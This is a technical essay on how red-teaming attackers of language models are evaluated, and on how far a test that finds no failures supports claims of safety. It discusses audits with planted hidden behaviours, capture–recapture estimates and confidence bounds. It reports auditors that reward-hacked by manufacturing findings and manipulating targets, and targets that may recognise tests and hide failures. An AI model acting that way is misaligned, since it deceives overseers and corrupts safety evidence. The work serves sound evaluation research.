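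Detection rates differ widely between faults. Using ordinary chat, the agent identified a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but its tendency to agree with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. With the extra transcripts, the figures were 37 and 41 respectively. Repeated runs mostly find the easy faults again, so a tester can't use the average rate of 35.5% to calculate that a few more runs would find nearly everything.

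These rates don't apply to a one-pass generator, because the agent had to work out which behaviour was hidden, whereas a generator is given a description of the behaviour and has to find an input that elicits it. To test a generator, a developer could train several models to refuse a list of requests except when an attack uses one particular strategy, then count how many of those strategies the generator discovers.

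### Auditors trained on planted failures

Planted failures can also supply the reward for training an auditor. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 this way to investigate targets over many turns of conversation. The resulting auditors are learned attackers, but unlike one-pass generators, they read the target's responses as they work.

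Two reward designs failed. The first scored how concerning the target's behaviour looked, using ordinary production models as targets. The second was a yes-or-no reward on targets whose system prompts contained a hidden behaviour. Auditors trained with these rewards learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established, and the yes-or-no reward also led to aggressive, manipulative questioning.

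Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario and reward the better one. This reward was harder to exploit, but false alarms remained a problem. If every training target has a hidden fault, an auditor that always reports a fault is never wrong to do so. So they added targets with no planted behaviour, which made up half of each training batch in their best version.

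| | Trained Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit quality | 72.7 | 68.0 |
| Realism | 14.0 | 13.1 |

The trained auditor also scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms, and its realism score had risen from 4.6 during training. Its combined score matched that of Opus 4.6, a much larger model. The auditor also transferred to AuditBench's models, whose behaviours are in their weights rather than in a system prompt. Audit quality is a score for the investigation, so 72.7 doesn't mean that the auditor finds 72.7% of hidden behaviours.

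Targets meant to be fault-free are useful only if they have no faults. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports studies in which an automated auditor checked scientific results and data. The researchers read every flag it raised on supposedly clean items and found that some of the defects were real and that they had introduced these defects themselves while building the items. Counting those flags as false alarms would have lowered the auditor's score for correct findings.

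AuditBench had a similar accident. Because of a mistake in its KTO training data, the affected models learned to add invented user messages to their answers, and Sheshadri and colleagues had to retrain them and repeat the experiments.

### Whether planted failures resemble natural ones

The main objection to this method is that planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones, or of a different kind. Developers usually plant a failure by fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples, which can leave a recognisable mark. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models and found such marks in the internal activity of models with planted traits. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* likewise found that weight changes were concentrated in a few directions. A fault that emerges gradually in ordinary training might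 be more spread out.

An attacker with access only to text can't detect these marks directly, so the objection applies most strongly to tools that inspect the model's internals. But the success of raw-text continuation on document-trained models suggests that text-only methods can also use shortcuts.

Developers can check for some of these shortcuts before using a planted model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes testing whether a classifier can tell the planted model's written reasoning from the original model's. If the two are indistinguishable, the classifier is right 50% of the time. A second check is to look for words related to the planted behaviour in the differences between the two models' internal activity. A perfectly natural model would show none.

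A tester can also report sensitivity separately for easy and hard faults. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) does this for errors planted in research claims. Claude models inserted the errors and GPT-5.6 looked for them, so that the same model family didn't do both. Other models then rated how hard each error was to spot, without being told which system had produced the claim.

Planting the same problem at different strengths shows how the detection rate depends on the problem's size. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) tested a method that looks for types of input on which a model makes more errors than usual. In simulations with a normal error rate of 40%, the method found a planted problem about 80% of the time only if the problem raised the error rate by at least 36 percentage points. In one of the three settings, it took 46 points. Planting only very large problems would have made the method look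 reliable.

None of these replies accounts for differences between kinds of fault. An attacker's measured sensitivity to one kind is weak evidence of its sensitivity to another. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes a group of small language-model agents that were effective at jailbreaks but poor at finding nine security flaws planted in a short C program. Variety and persistence helped with jailbreaking, while finding the flaws required reasoning across several files.

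Sensitivity measured on planted faults can be too high or too low. If planted faults are easier to find than natural ones, it is too high, so an attacker that does badly on them is probably weak, but one that does well may be weak too. Faults that a developer has trained a model to hide, as in AuditBench, may be harder to find than ordinary weaknesses, which would make the measured sensitivity too low.

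A tester can instead use natural failures that people have already documented in an older model. The tester runs the attacker on that model without giving it the list of failures and counts how many of them it finds. These failures are real, but they include only those that people managed to find, and the attacker's training data may have included descriptions of them.

### Comparing two attackers

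A second attacker can help estimate how many natural failures remain. The method, called capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals. A biologist marks the animals caught on one day and checks what share of the next day's catch is already marked.

Suppose attacker A finds 40 distinct failures in a target, attacker B finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. A found 20 of B's 30, which suggests that A finds about two thirds of all failures. If A's 40 failures are two thirds of the total, the total is 60. In general,

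estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60.

Together the attackers found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 distinct failures, so about 10 remain unfound. The estimate also gives each attacker's sensitivity, about 67% for A and 50% for B. Like the Good–Turing estimate described earlier, it uses repeated finds, but here the repeats are failures that both attackers found. Chance alone makes the estimate rough, and with these numbers a 95% interval for the total runs from 50, the number already found, to about 70.

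The calculation assumes that A is equally likely to find a failure whether or not B finds it. Attackers that learned from similar data usually violate this assumption, because they tend to find the same easy failures and miss the same hard ones. Suppose the target has 100 failures, and 40 of them require a strategy that neither attacker ever writes. The attackers can find only the other 60, so they produce the same lists as before and the same estimate of 60. The tester therefore expects 10 undiscovered failures, although 50 remain.

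The same thing happens in milder form if some failures are merely harder for both attackers. Let p be the probability that A finds a given failure and q the probability that B does. With many failures,

estimated total / true total ≈ mean(p) × mean(q) / [mean(p) × mean(q) + cov(p, q)],

where the means are over all the failures and cov(p, q), the covariance, is positive when A and B tend to find the same ones. In the example, A finds 40% of the 100 failures and B finds 30%. Their lists would share 12 failures if the attackers were independent across all 100, but they share 20. The covariance is 0.08, and the ratio is 0.12 / 0.20, or 60%.

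Two attackers that share a judge will both miss any failure it can't recognise, even if the attackers are very different. Sharing a list of behaviours causes the same problem. Gaikwad (2026) points out in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that an attacker working from a predefined set of harms can't reveal one that its developers left out. He found harms in a current open-weight model that appeared with prompts in other languages but not on English benchmarks. Two attackers that write only in English could find almost the same failures and still miss all of these harms.

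Running both attackers for longer doesn't remove a blind spot. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove that repeated testing and repair eventually deals with every attack in a finite set if repairs work and last, and if each remaining attack has at least some fixed chance, ε, of discovery in every round. With 100 attacks and an ε of 1%, about 760 rounds are enough to find and repair all of them with 95% probability. The guarantee doesn't hold if even one attack has no chance of discovery, and Majumdar and Chavan note that greater diversity doesn't show that every attack has the minimum chance.

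The estimate can also be too high. If A specialises in persuasion and B in encodings, their lists may share few failures even if each is nearly complete for its own kind. False alarms also raise the estimate, since two attackers are unlikely to produce the same ones by accident. If five of the failures that only A found and five that only B found were the judge's mistakes, the corrected estimate would be (35 × 25) / 20, or about 44 instead of 60. A stricter rule for deciding when two attacks reveal the same failure raises the estimate too, because it leaves fewer matches.

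The best second attacker is therefore one that is likely to miss different failures from the first, and a human team is an obvious choice. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) gives an example from checking benchmark tasks for errors. All five language models flagged a solution that silently dropped two samples, but the expert reviewers missed it, probably because the solution's author knew why the samples had gone. Since the models all noticed the same problem, they may also overlook the same problems, so comparing any two of them could make a test look more complete than it is.

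### Searching where the generator failed

The third method is to search directly for failures the generator missed. Developers more often check the failures it reports. For instance, in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), experts review a sample of reported failures to estimate the false alarm rate, but none of the paper's six measures estimates how many failures the system missed.

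To estimate misses, a tester can take the behaviours that the generator failed to elicit, draw a random sample, and run an expensive iterative search on each one. Suppose a generator breaks 700 of 1,000 behaviours and fails on 300. The tester searches on 60 of those 300, and the search breaks 15, or 25%. Applied to all 300, that rate implies about 75 misses. If G is the number of behaviours the generator broke, F the number it didn't, and s the share of the sample that the search broke, then

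miss rate ≥ F × s / (G + F × s) = 75 / 775, or about 10%.

The sample has to be random, because if the tester picks the behaviours that look easiest to break, the search will succeed more often than it would on the other 240. With 60 behaviours in the sample, the 95% interval for s is about 16% to 37%, so the number of misses this search could find is between roughly 47 and 112. A person should confirm the search's successes, because each of the judge's false alarms would otherwise count as a miss by the generator.

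Sampling reduces the search time from 103 hours for all 300 behaviours to about 21 hours for 60 searches, based on the 20.6 minutes per GCG search reported for AdvPrompter's comparison.

The generator may have missed some failures only because it had fewer queries than the search. To check, the tester can give it as many queries on the sampled behaviours as the search used. If it then breaks most of the 15, it could already write the right attacks but did so too rarely. If it still breaks none, it probably lacks the strategy.

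The result is only a lower bound on the miss rate, because the search misses failures too. In the tests on defended models described earlier, using GCG to check AmpleGCG would have revealed many misses on Llama-3-8B. The same check would have revealed none on the model with circuit breakers, where GCG also failed, even though IHO broke most of the same behaviours.

A tester can try to correct for this by measuring how sensitive the search is, for example by running it on a random sample of the behaviours that the generator did break. If the search breaks 80% of those, the tester might assume that it also found 80% of the generator's misses and raise the estimate from 75 to about 94. This is capture–recapture again, with the search as the second attacker. The corrected figure is probably still too low, because the behaviours that the generator failed to break are likely to be harder for the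 search as well.

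## What a test that finds nothing supports

After a clean result, a tester may want to draw any of three conclusions:

- this attacker rarely succeeds against this target;
- failures will be rare when people use the target;
- no attacker can make the target fail.

A test that finds no failures gives an upper limit on how often the attacker succeeds. Drawing a conclusion about failures in use also requires an assumption about how the test inputs relate to what users send. The result can't show that no attacker would succeed.

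### This attacker rarely succeeds

Suppose each attempt has the same probability p of success, independently of the others. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The tester can rule out any value of p that would have made a clean result unlikely. If "unlikely" means a chance below 5%, the largest value that remains is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −log 0.05 is almost exactly 3. With no successes in 520 attempts, the limit is 0.57%, or about one in 174. Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalised this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983.

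The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above 0.57%, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The tester can't conclude from this that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.57%. Much lower rates remain possible. Kaur calculates that a target that fails on 0.1% of attempts would still pass a 520-attempt test 59% of the time.

Pooling attempts across behaviours can make the limit look tighter than it is. If a tester makes 500 attempts on each of 100 behaviours and all 50,000 fail, the limit on the average over all 100 is 0.006%. The limit for any one behaviour, based on its own 500 attempts, is 0.6%. For a limit that covers all 100 behaviours at once, the tester can replace 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/100, which gives 1.5%.

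These limits also apply only to failures the judge detects. If it detects 80% of them, the tester has to divide the limit by 0.8, which raises it from 0.57% to 0.72%. Responses the judge can't score raise the limit further. Noumi and colleagues expect successful attacks to be overrepresented among these responses, because a response is more likely to hedge, break off or trigger a provider's block when the attack is working. If a quarter of successful attacks produce a response the judge can't score, it detects only 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of successes, and the limit becomes 0.96%. Without an estimate of that share, a tester with 40 unscored responses out of 520 would know only that between 0 and 40 attacks succeeded.

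### Correlated attacks and adaptive campaigns

Independent draws from a fixed generator on one behaviour satisfy the rule's assumption, even if nearly all of them use the same trick, so the limit is valid for that generator on that behaviour. The assumption does not hold when the attacks are related, such as 25 rewordings of one template. If one rewording fails, the others probably will too, so 25 failures provide less information than they would if the attacks were unrelated.

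Survey statisticians correct for this with a formula that Kaur applies to safety tests:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within one. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 attempts are worth about 153, and the limit rises from 0.57% to about 1.9%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a model of the correlation itself for the final figure. In the extreme case, every attack in a family gives the same result. Then 520 attacks from five families are worth five attempts, and the limit is 45%.

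The tester cannot estimate ρ from a clean result, because every outcome is the same, and has to estimate it on an older or weaker target, where some attacks succeed.

The right sample size also depends on what the tester wants to generalise to. If the tester wants to draw a conclusion about attackers trained in a certain way, rather than about one set of weights, each training run counts as one sample. Tava's runs used the same set-up but ended with different mixes of strategies, so even 10,000 attacks from one run are weak evidence about what the next run would find.

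Kaur gives an example of this problem from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts with five responses to each, and reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the rate per response can't be calculated because the card doesn't include the number of harmful responses among the 1,640.

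When an attacker bases each query on the responses to earlier ones, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes 100 queries. A second trial starts again with a new seed or operator and no memory of the first.

Ten campaigns of 100 queries each that find no failures support an upper bound of 26% on the success rate per campaign. Treating the 1,000 queries as independent would give a bound of 0.3%, which is far too optimistic. The tester needs 59 clean campaigns to bring the bound per campaign below 5%. A clean campaign can still be stronger evidence than a single failed query, because a whole campaign is much more likely to succeed than one query.

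### Failures are rare in use

Everything so far concerns inputs that the attacker writes. Users write different inputs, and a limit on the failure rate for the attacker's inputs implies nothing about the failure rate for users' inputs unless the tester assumes some link between the two.

Suppose a target fails on every request in Welsh, and Welsh makes up 5% of users' requests but only one in 10,000 of the attacker's prompts. A test with 520 attacks would find no failures about 95% of the time, yet the target would fail on one in 20 of users' requests.

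One possible link is a limit on how different the two sets of inputs can be. If no input is more than w times as common in use as in the test, then

failure rate in use ≤ w × failure rate in the test.

With w at 10, a limit of 0.57% in the test becomes 5.7% in use. In the Welsh example w is at least 500, so the limit is at least 285%, which doesn't rule out any failure rate. If users send something that the attacker never writes, no value of w is large enough.

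Testers may prefer to assume that attacks are harder to resist than ordinary requests, so a target that withstands them will do even better in use. This assumption is reasonable for failures that take deliberate effort to produce, but poor for failures that ordinary inputs can trigger and the attacker never tried.

Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By one measure of similarity in wording, benchmark prompts averaged 0.18 with each other and 0.057 with the user queries. The queries came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks might be much closer to what real attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

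A test can also miss failures on the prompts it contains, because a target that samples its responses may refuse a request many times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely response, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 sampled responses per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one response that the judge flagged. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of the flagged responses may be false alarms, which add up over so many samples. Angell and colleagues also found that even innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

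### No attacker can succeed

For a given behaviour, let v be the highest probability with which any input makes the target show it. Whatever input an attacker finds, its probability of success can't be greater than v, so

best success found ≤ v.

The highest success rate found by any attacker is a lower limit on the target's worst-case vulnerability. If every attack fails, that limit is zero, and the tester already knew that vulnerability couldn't be below zero. Adding more attackers can raise the lower limit but never produces an upper one. For instance, GCG broke none of the held-out behaviours on the model with circuit breakers, but IHO broke most of them.

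An upper limit requires a proof that covers every allowed input, including those nobody tried. Majumdar and Chavan mention erase-and-check, a method that certifies a system against attacks that change up to a fixed number of tokens. This guarantee depends on a safety filter that recognises the harmful request without the attack, and it doesn't cover other kinds of attack.

Repeated repair doesn't support this conclusion either if the set of possible attacks keeps growing, for instance because the developer allows longer conversations. Majumdar and Chavan show that a developer can then eventually block each attack while the system always remains vulnerable to others. For example, if the possible attacks are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and the defence blocks the first t attacks after t rounds, every attack is eventually blocked, but attack t + 1 still works after round t.

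### How strong the evidence is

In July 2026, Kaur proposed using a likelihood ratio to measure how far a test result should change a tester's mind about the target, which a confidence limit doesn't measure. The ratio compares how probable the result is if the target is unsafe with how probable it is if the target is safe. Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, claims no new mathematics. The analysis combines Bayes' rule with the 1983 work on zero counts and corrections for clustered samples that survey statisticians have used since the 1960s.

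Let q₁ be the probability that one run of the test elicits harm from an unsafe model, and q₀ the same probability for a safe one. After n independent clean runs, the odds that the target is unsafe change by a factor of

Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n.

Kaur expresses the strength of the evidence in bits, as |log₂ Λ|, so that each bit halves the odds.

If an attacker succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one clean run gives a likelihood ratio of Λ = 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, or 3.17 bits of evidence for safety. If a second attacker succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, one clean run gives Λ = 0.1/0.15 = 2/3. Five clean runs give (2/3)^5, or about 1/7.6, which is 2.92 bits. Five clean runs of the second attacker are therefore weaker evidence of safety than one of the first, although both attackers have the same success rate against unsafe models. An attacker may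 often succeed against safe models if "safe" models can have tolerable failures, because a strong attacker can find those failures too.

How much evidence the tester needs depends on how bad releasing an unsafe model is compared with delaying a safe one. If it is 100 times as bad, release is the better choice once the odds that the model is unsafe are below 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, three runs of the more discriminating attacker that find no failures are enough. With a fixed list of prompts, if a safe model fails half as often as an unsafe one, the tester needs 915 prompts with no failures when the unsafe model fails on 1% of them, and 92,097 when it fails on 0.01%.

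Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and an unsafe model assumed to fail on 1% of them, a clean result provides 3.78 bits of evidence and one failure provides 2.77. Both results favour the safe model, because an unsafe model would be expected to fail about five times. A confirmed failure still proves that the target can fail, whichever failure rate the result favours.

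The analysis assumes that the runs are independent and that the target is one of two types. It also requires both success rates. To estimate q₁, the tester needs models known to be unsafe. To estimate q₀, the tester needs models known to be acceptable, which are harder to identify. If the tester can only put an upper limit on q₀, using that limit gives a cautious estimate of the strength of the evidence. Kaur chose the values 0.9, 0.1 and 0.85 to illustrate the method and did not measure them on real attackers.

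### An attacker that finds 18 of 20 planted failures

Planted failures supply the missing rate when the question is whether a particular type of failure exists. Suppose a tester plants 20 failures in copies of a model and the attacker finds 18, so that its estimated sensitivity is 90%. It then finds nothing in the real target. If π is the probability before the test that such a failure exists, s the sensitivity, and f the chance of a false alarm on a target without one, Bayes' rule gives

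P(failure exists | clean result) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

If a model is as likely as not to have a flaw, and the test misses the flaw 10% of the time and gives no false alarms, a clean result lowers the probability of the flaw from 50% to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%.

But the 95% confidence interval for 18 out of 20 runs from 68% to 99%, and at the lower limit the probability that the failure exists is 24%. The starting probability matters even more:

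| Probability before the test | After, if sensitivity is 90% | After, if sensitivity is 68% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3% |
| 50% | 9% | 24% |
| 90% | 47% | 74% |

A starting assumption of a 50% chance that a model has a failure is often too low. The UK AI Security Institute reportedly found universal jailbreaks before GPT-5.6's launch, so a tester looking for that kind of failure in a similar model should start with a probability much closer to 90%.

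False alarms weaken the evidence slightly. If the test raises one on 20% of fault-free targets, fewer of those targets get a clean result, and the chance that a target with a clean result has a fault rises from 9% to 11%. Unrealistic planted failures can weaken the evidence more. If the attacker finds 90% of planted failures but only half of natural ones, that chance is 33% rather than 9%.

Running the attacker again helps only if its misses vary between runs. If each run had an independent 10% chance of missing the failure, a second clean run would reduce the probability that the model has it from 9% to 1%. But the attacker may miss the same two planted failures every time because it never writes the strategy they require, in which case a second clean run would leave the probability at 9%. The tester can check whether the misses vary by rerunning the attacker on those two failures.

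### If the target recognises the test

The calculation assumes that the real target behaves in the test as the planted models did. Kaur points out that if a target recognises a test and behaves better during it, the sensitivity measured on other models is too high for that target. The target may do this strategically, or it may be more cautious when an input resembles its safety training.

Suppose a target that has the failure also has a 50% chance of recognising this kind of test and never showing the failure there. The attacker's sensitivity is then 45% instead of 90%, and a clean result reduces the probability of a failure from 50% only to 35%. More testing of the same kind barely helps, because a target that recognises the test hides the failure in every run. Even unlimited clean runs by a perfect attacker would only reduce the probability to 33%. If the target always recognises the test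 and hides the failure, a clean result leaves the probability at 50%.

The tester can plant failures that disappear when a model recognises a test, and measure how often the attacker still finds them. This helps only if the models with planted failures recognise tests about as easily as the target does. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) discuss a more ambitious approach, in which a tester constructs a set of inputs so broad that anything the target might meet in use has some chance of appearing, however small, and then estimates the probability of failure across the whole set. The target would have no test to recognise, but the probability of failure could be far too small to measure by ordinary sampling.

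### Failures too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton studied how to estimate such probabilities in small language models with one, two or four layers. Each method had to estimate how often random inputs would make a model produce a particular next token. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always have found nothing.

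Their most accurate methods used importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a distribution q that produces many more failures than the real distribution p, then corrects for this by weighting each one:

P(failure) = E[(p(x) / q(x)) × F(x)], where x is drawn from q,

and F(x) is 1 if input x causes a failure and 0 otherwise. Wu and Hilton adapted GCG for one of these methods, and they note that any red-teaming method can serve as q if the tester can compute the weights. A learned attacker could therefore do so too. If it writes a successful attack with probability one in 1,000, and users send the same text with probability one in a billion, each appearance of that attack counts as one millionth of a failure. This would replace the vague assumption that links a test to real use with an explicit calculation. But the tester would need a good model of what users send, and failures that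 the attacker never finds would still be missing from the estimate.

Wu and Hilton's other approach estimates the probability of a failure without needing to find one. It collects the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts and recombines the parts as if they were independent. With n inputs, this gives n² artificial samples, some of which may correspond to the rare output. The method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling. It could also work where searching for a failure is hopeless. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, for instance, nobody could find an input that produces a chosen output, but estimating that output's probability would be easy.

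Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for the rarest outputs, the searches often found no example and gave an estimate of zero, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. Their own method divides a rare event into a series of more common steps, much as a one-in-a-million event can be six successive one-in-ten events. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, it did better than recombination on two of the three models and nearly tied on the other. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate, so a tester worried about catastrophic failures might prefer it. But these experiments, like Wu and Hilton's, covered only single-token outputs from very small models, whereas a harmful answer usually takes many tokens.

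Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to full responses from larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B. They made the target less safe by altering its internal activity, sampled responses from this altered version, and weighted them by their probability under the original. With 500 samples, they could estimate harm probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the target's weights and estimates the probability for one request at a time.

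*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used still larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and tried to forecast failures on requests that had not been tested. The researchers measured the probability p that each test request would elicit a harmful answer. This can be informative even if no test response is harmful, because one request may have a one in 10,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer and another a one in a million chance. They gave each request a score of −log(−log p), then fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare such requests are.

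On this line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the best request in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the best in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, for the best in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the best in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 such requests. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Some were far off, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. In most of these experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes less work than sampling and judging whole responses.

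The method assumes that the tested and future requests come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt to the target. This holds when a tester uses a fixed one-pass generator and wants to predict what a larger sample from it would find. It doesn't hold for ordinary users or for an attacker that revises its requests.

The forecast can fail even when the test prompts and the prompts in use come from the same distribution. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) identify two conditions for an accurate forecast. The highest scores must continue along the line, and the test set must include the kinds of input that will cause the worst failures. If one prompt in 100 million is dangerous, a million test prompts will probably include none, but ten billion prompts in use will include about 100.

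One test of the forecast used real user prompts marked as toxic and scored each by the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a set of only 2,050. A forecast based on attacks from a trained generator can also be too low. If the generator uses some strategy once in 10,000 attacks, a sample of 1,000 will probably not contain it, and the forecast won't reflect how well that strategy works.

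### What a tester may write

Suppose a tester runs a trained generator and an iterative search on the same behaviours, and a person confirms every reported failure. The table gives wording for each pattern of results, where N is the number of queries the search used.

| Result | The tester may write | But not |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | "Neither method found a failure on the listed behaviours within its budget. The generator had found 18 of 20 planted failures." | "The model is robust to attack." |
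| Only the search succeeds | "The target can show this behaviour. A search found it in N queries, and 500 attacks from the generator did not." | "The failure is too hard to find to matter." |
| Only the generator succeeds | "The target can show this behaviour. The generator elicited it in 3 of 500 attempts, and a search with N queries did not." | "The failure is rare, because the search missed it." |

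When the generator and the search both find nothing, the tester can also say with 95% confidence that the generator succeeds on fewer than 0.6% of attempts on any one behaviour. The search adds evidence only if it can find failures that the generator misses. If it would find half of those, the 9% from the worked case falls to about 5%. As a first check, the tester can run the search on the two planted failures that the generator missed.

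When only the search succeeds, the finding that the generator rarely succeeds still holds, but the tester has direct evidence that the generator misses real failures. The generator's clean results on other behaviours therefore deserve less weight, especially where the tester ran no search. The N queries are a rough upper limit on the effort someone with the same tools would need to produce the failure, since an easier attack may exist.

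When only the generator succeeds, the tester should also report whether it was trained on this target. If it was, an outsider without the generator might need to do similar training to find the same attack, unless someone publishes the attack. If the developer then trains the target on the generator's attacks and the same generator later finds nothing, that result is evidence only that the target now resists this generator.
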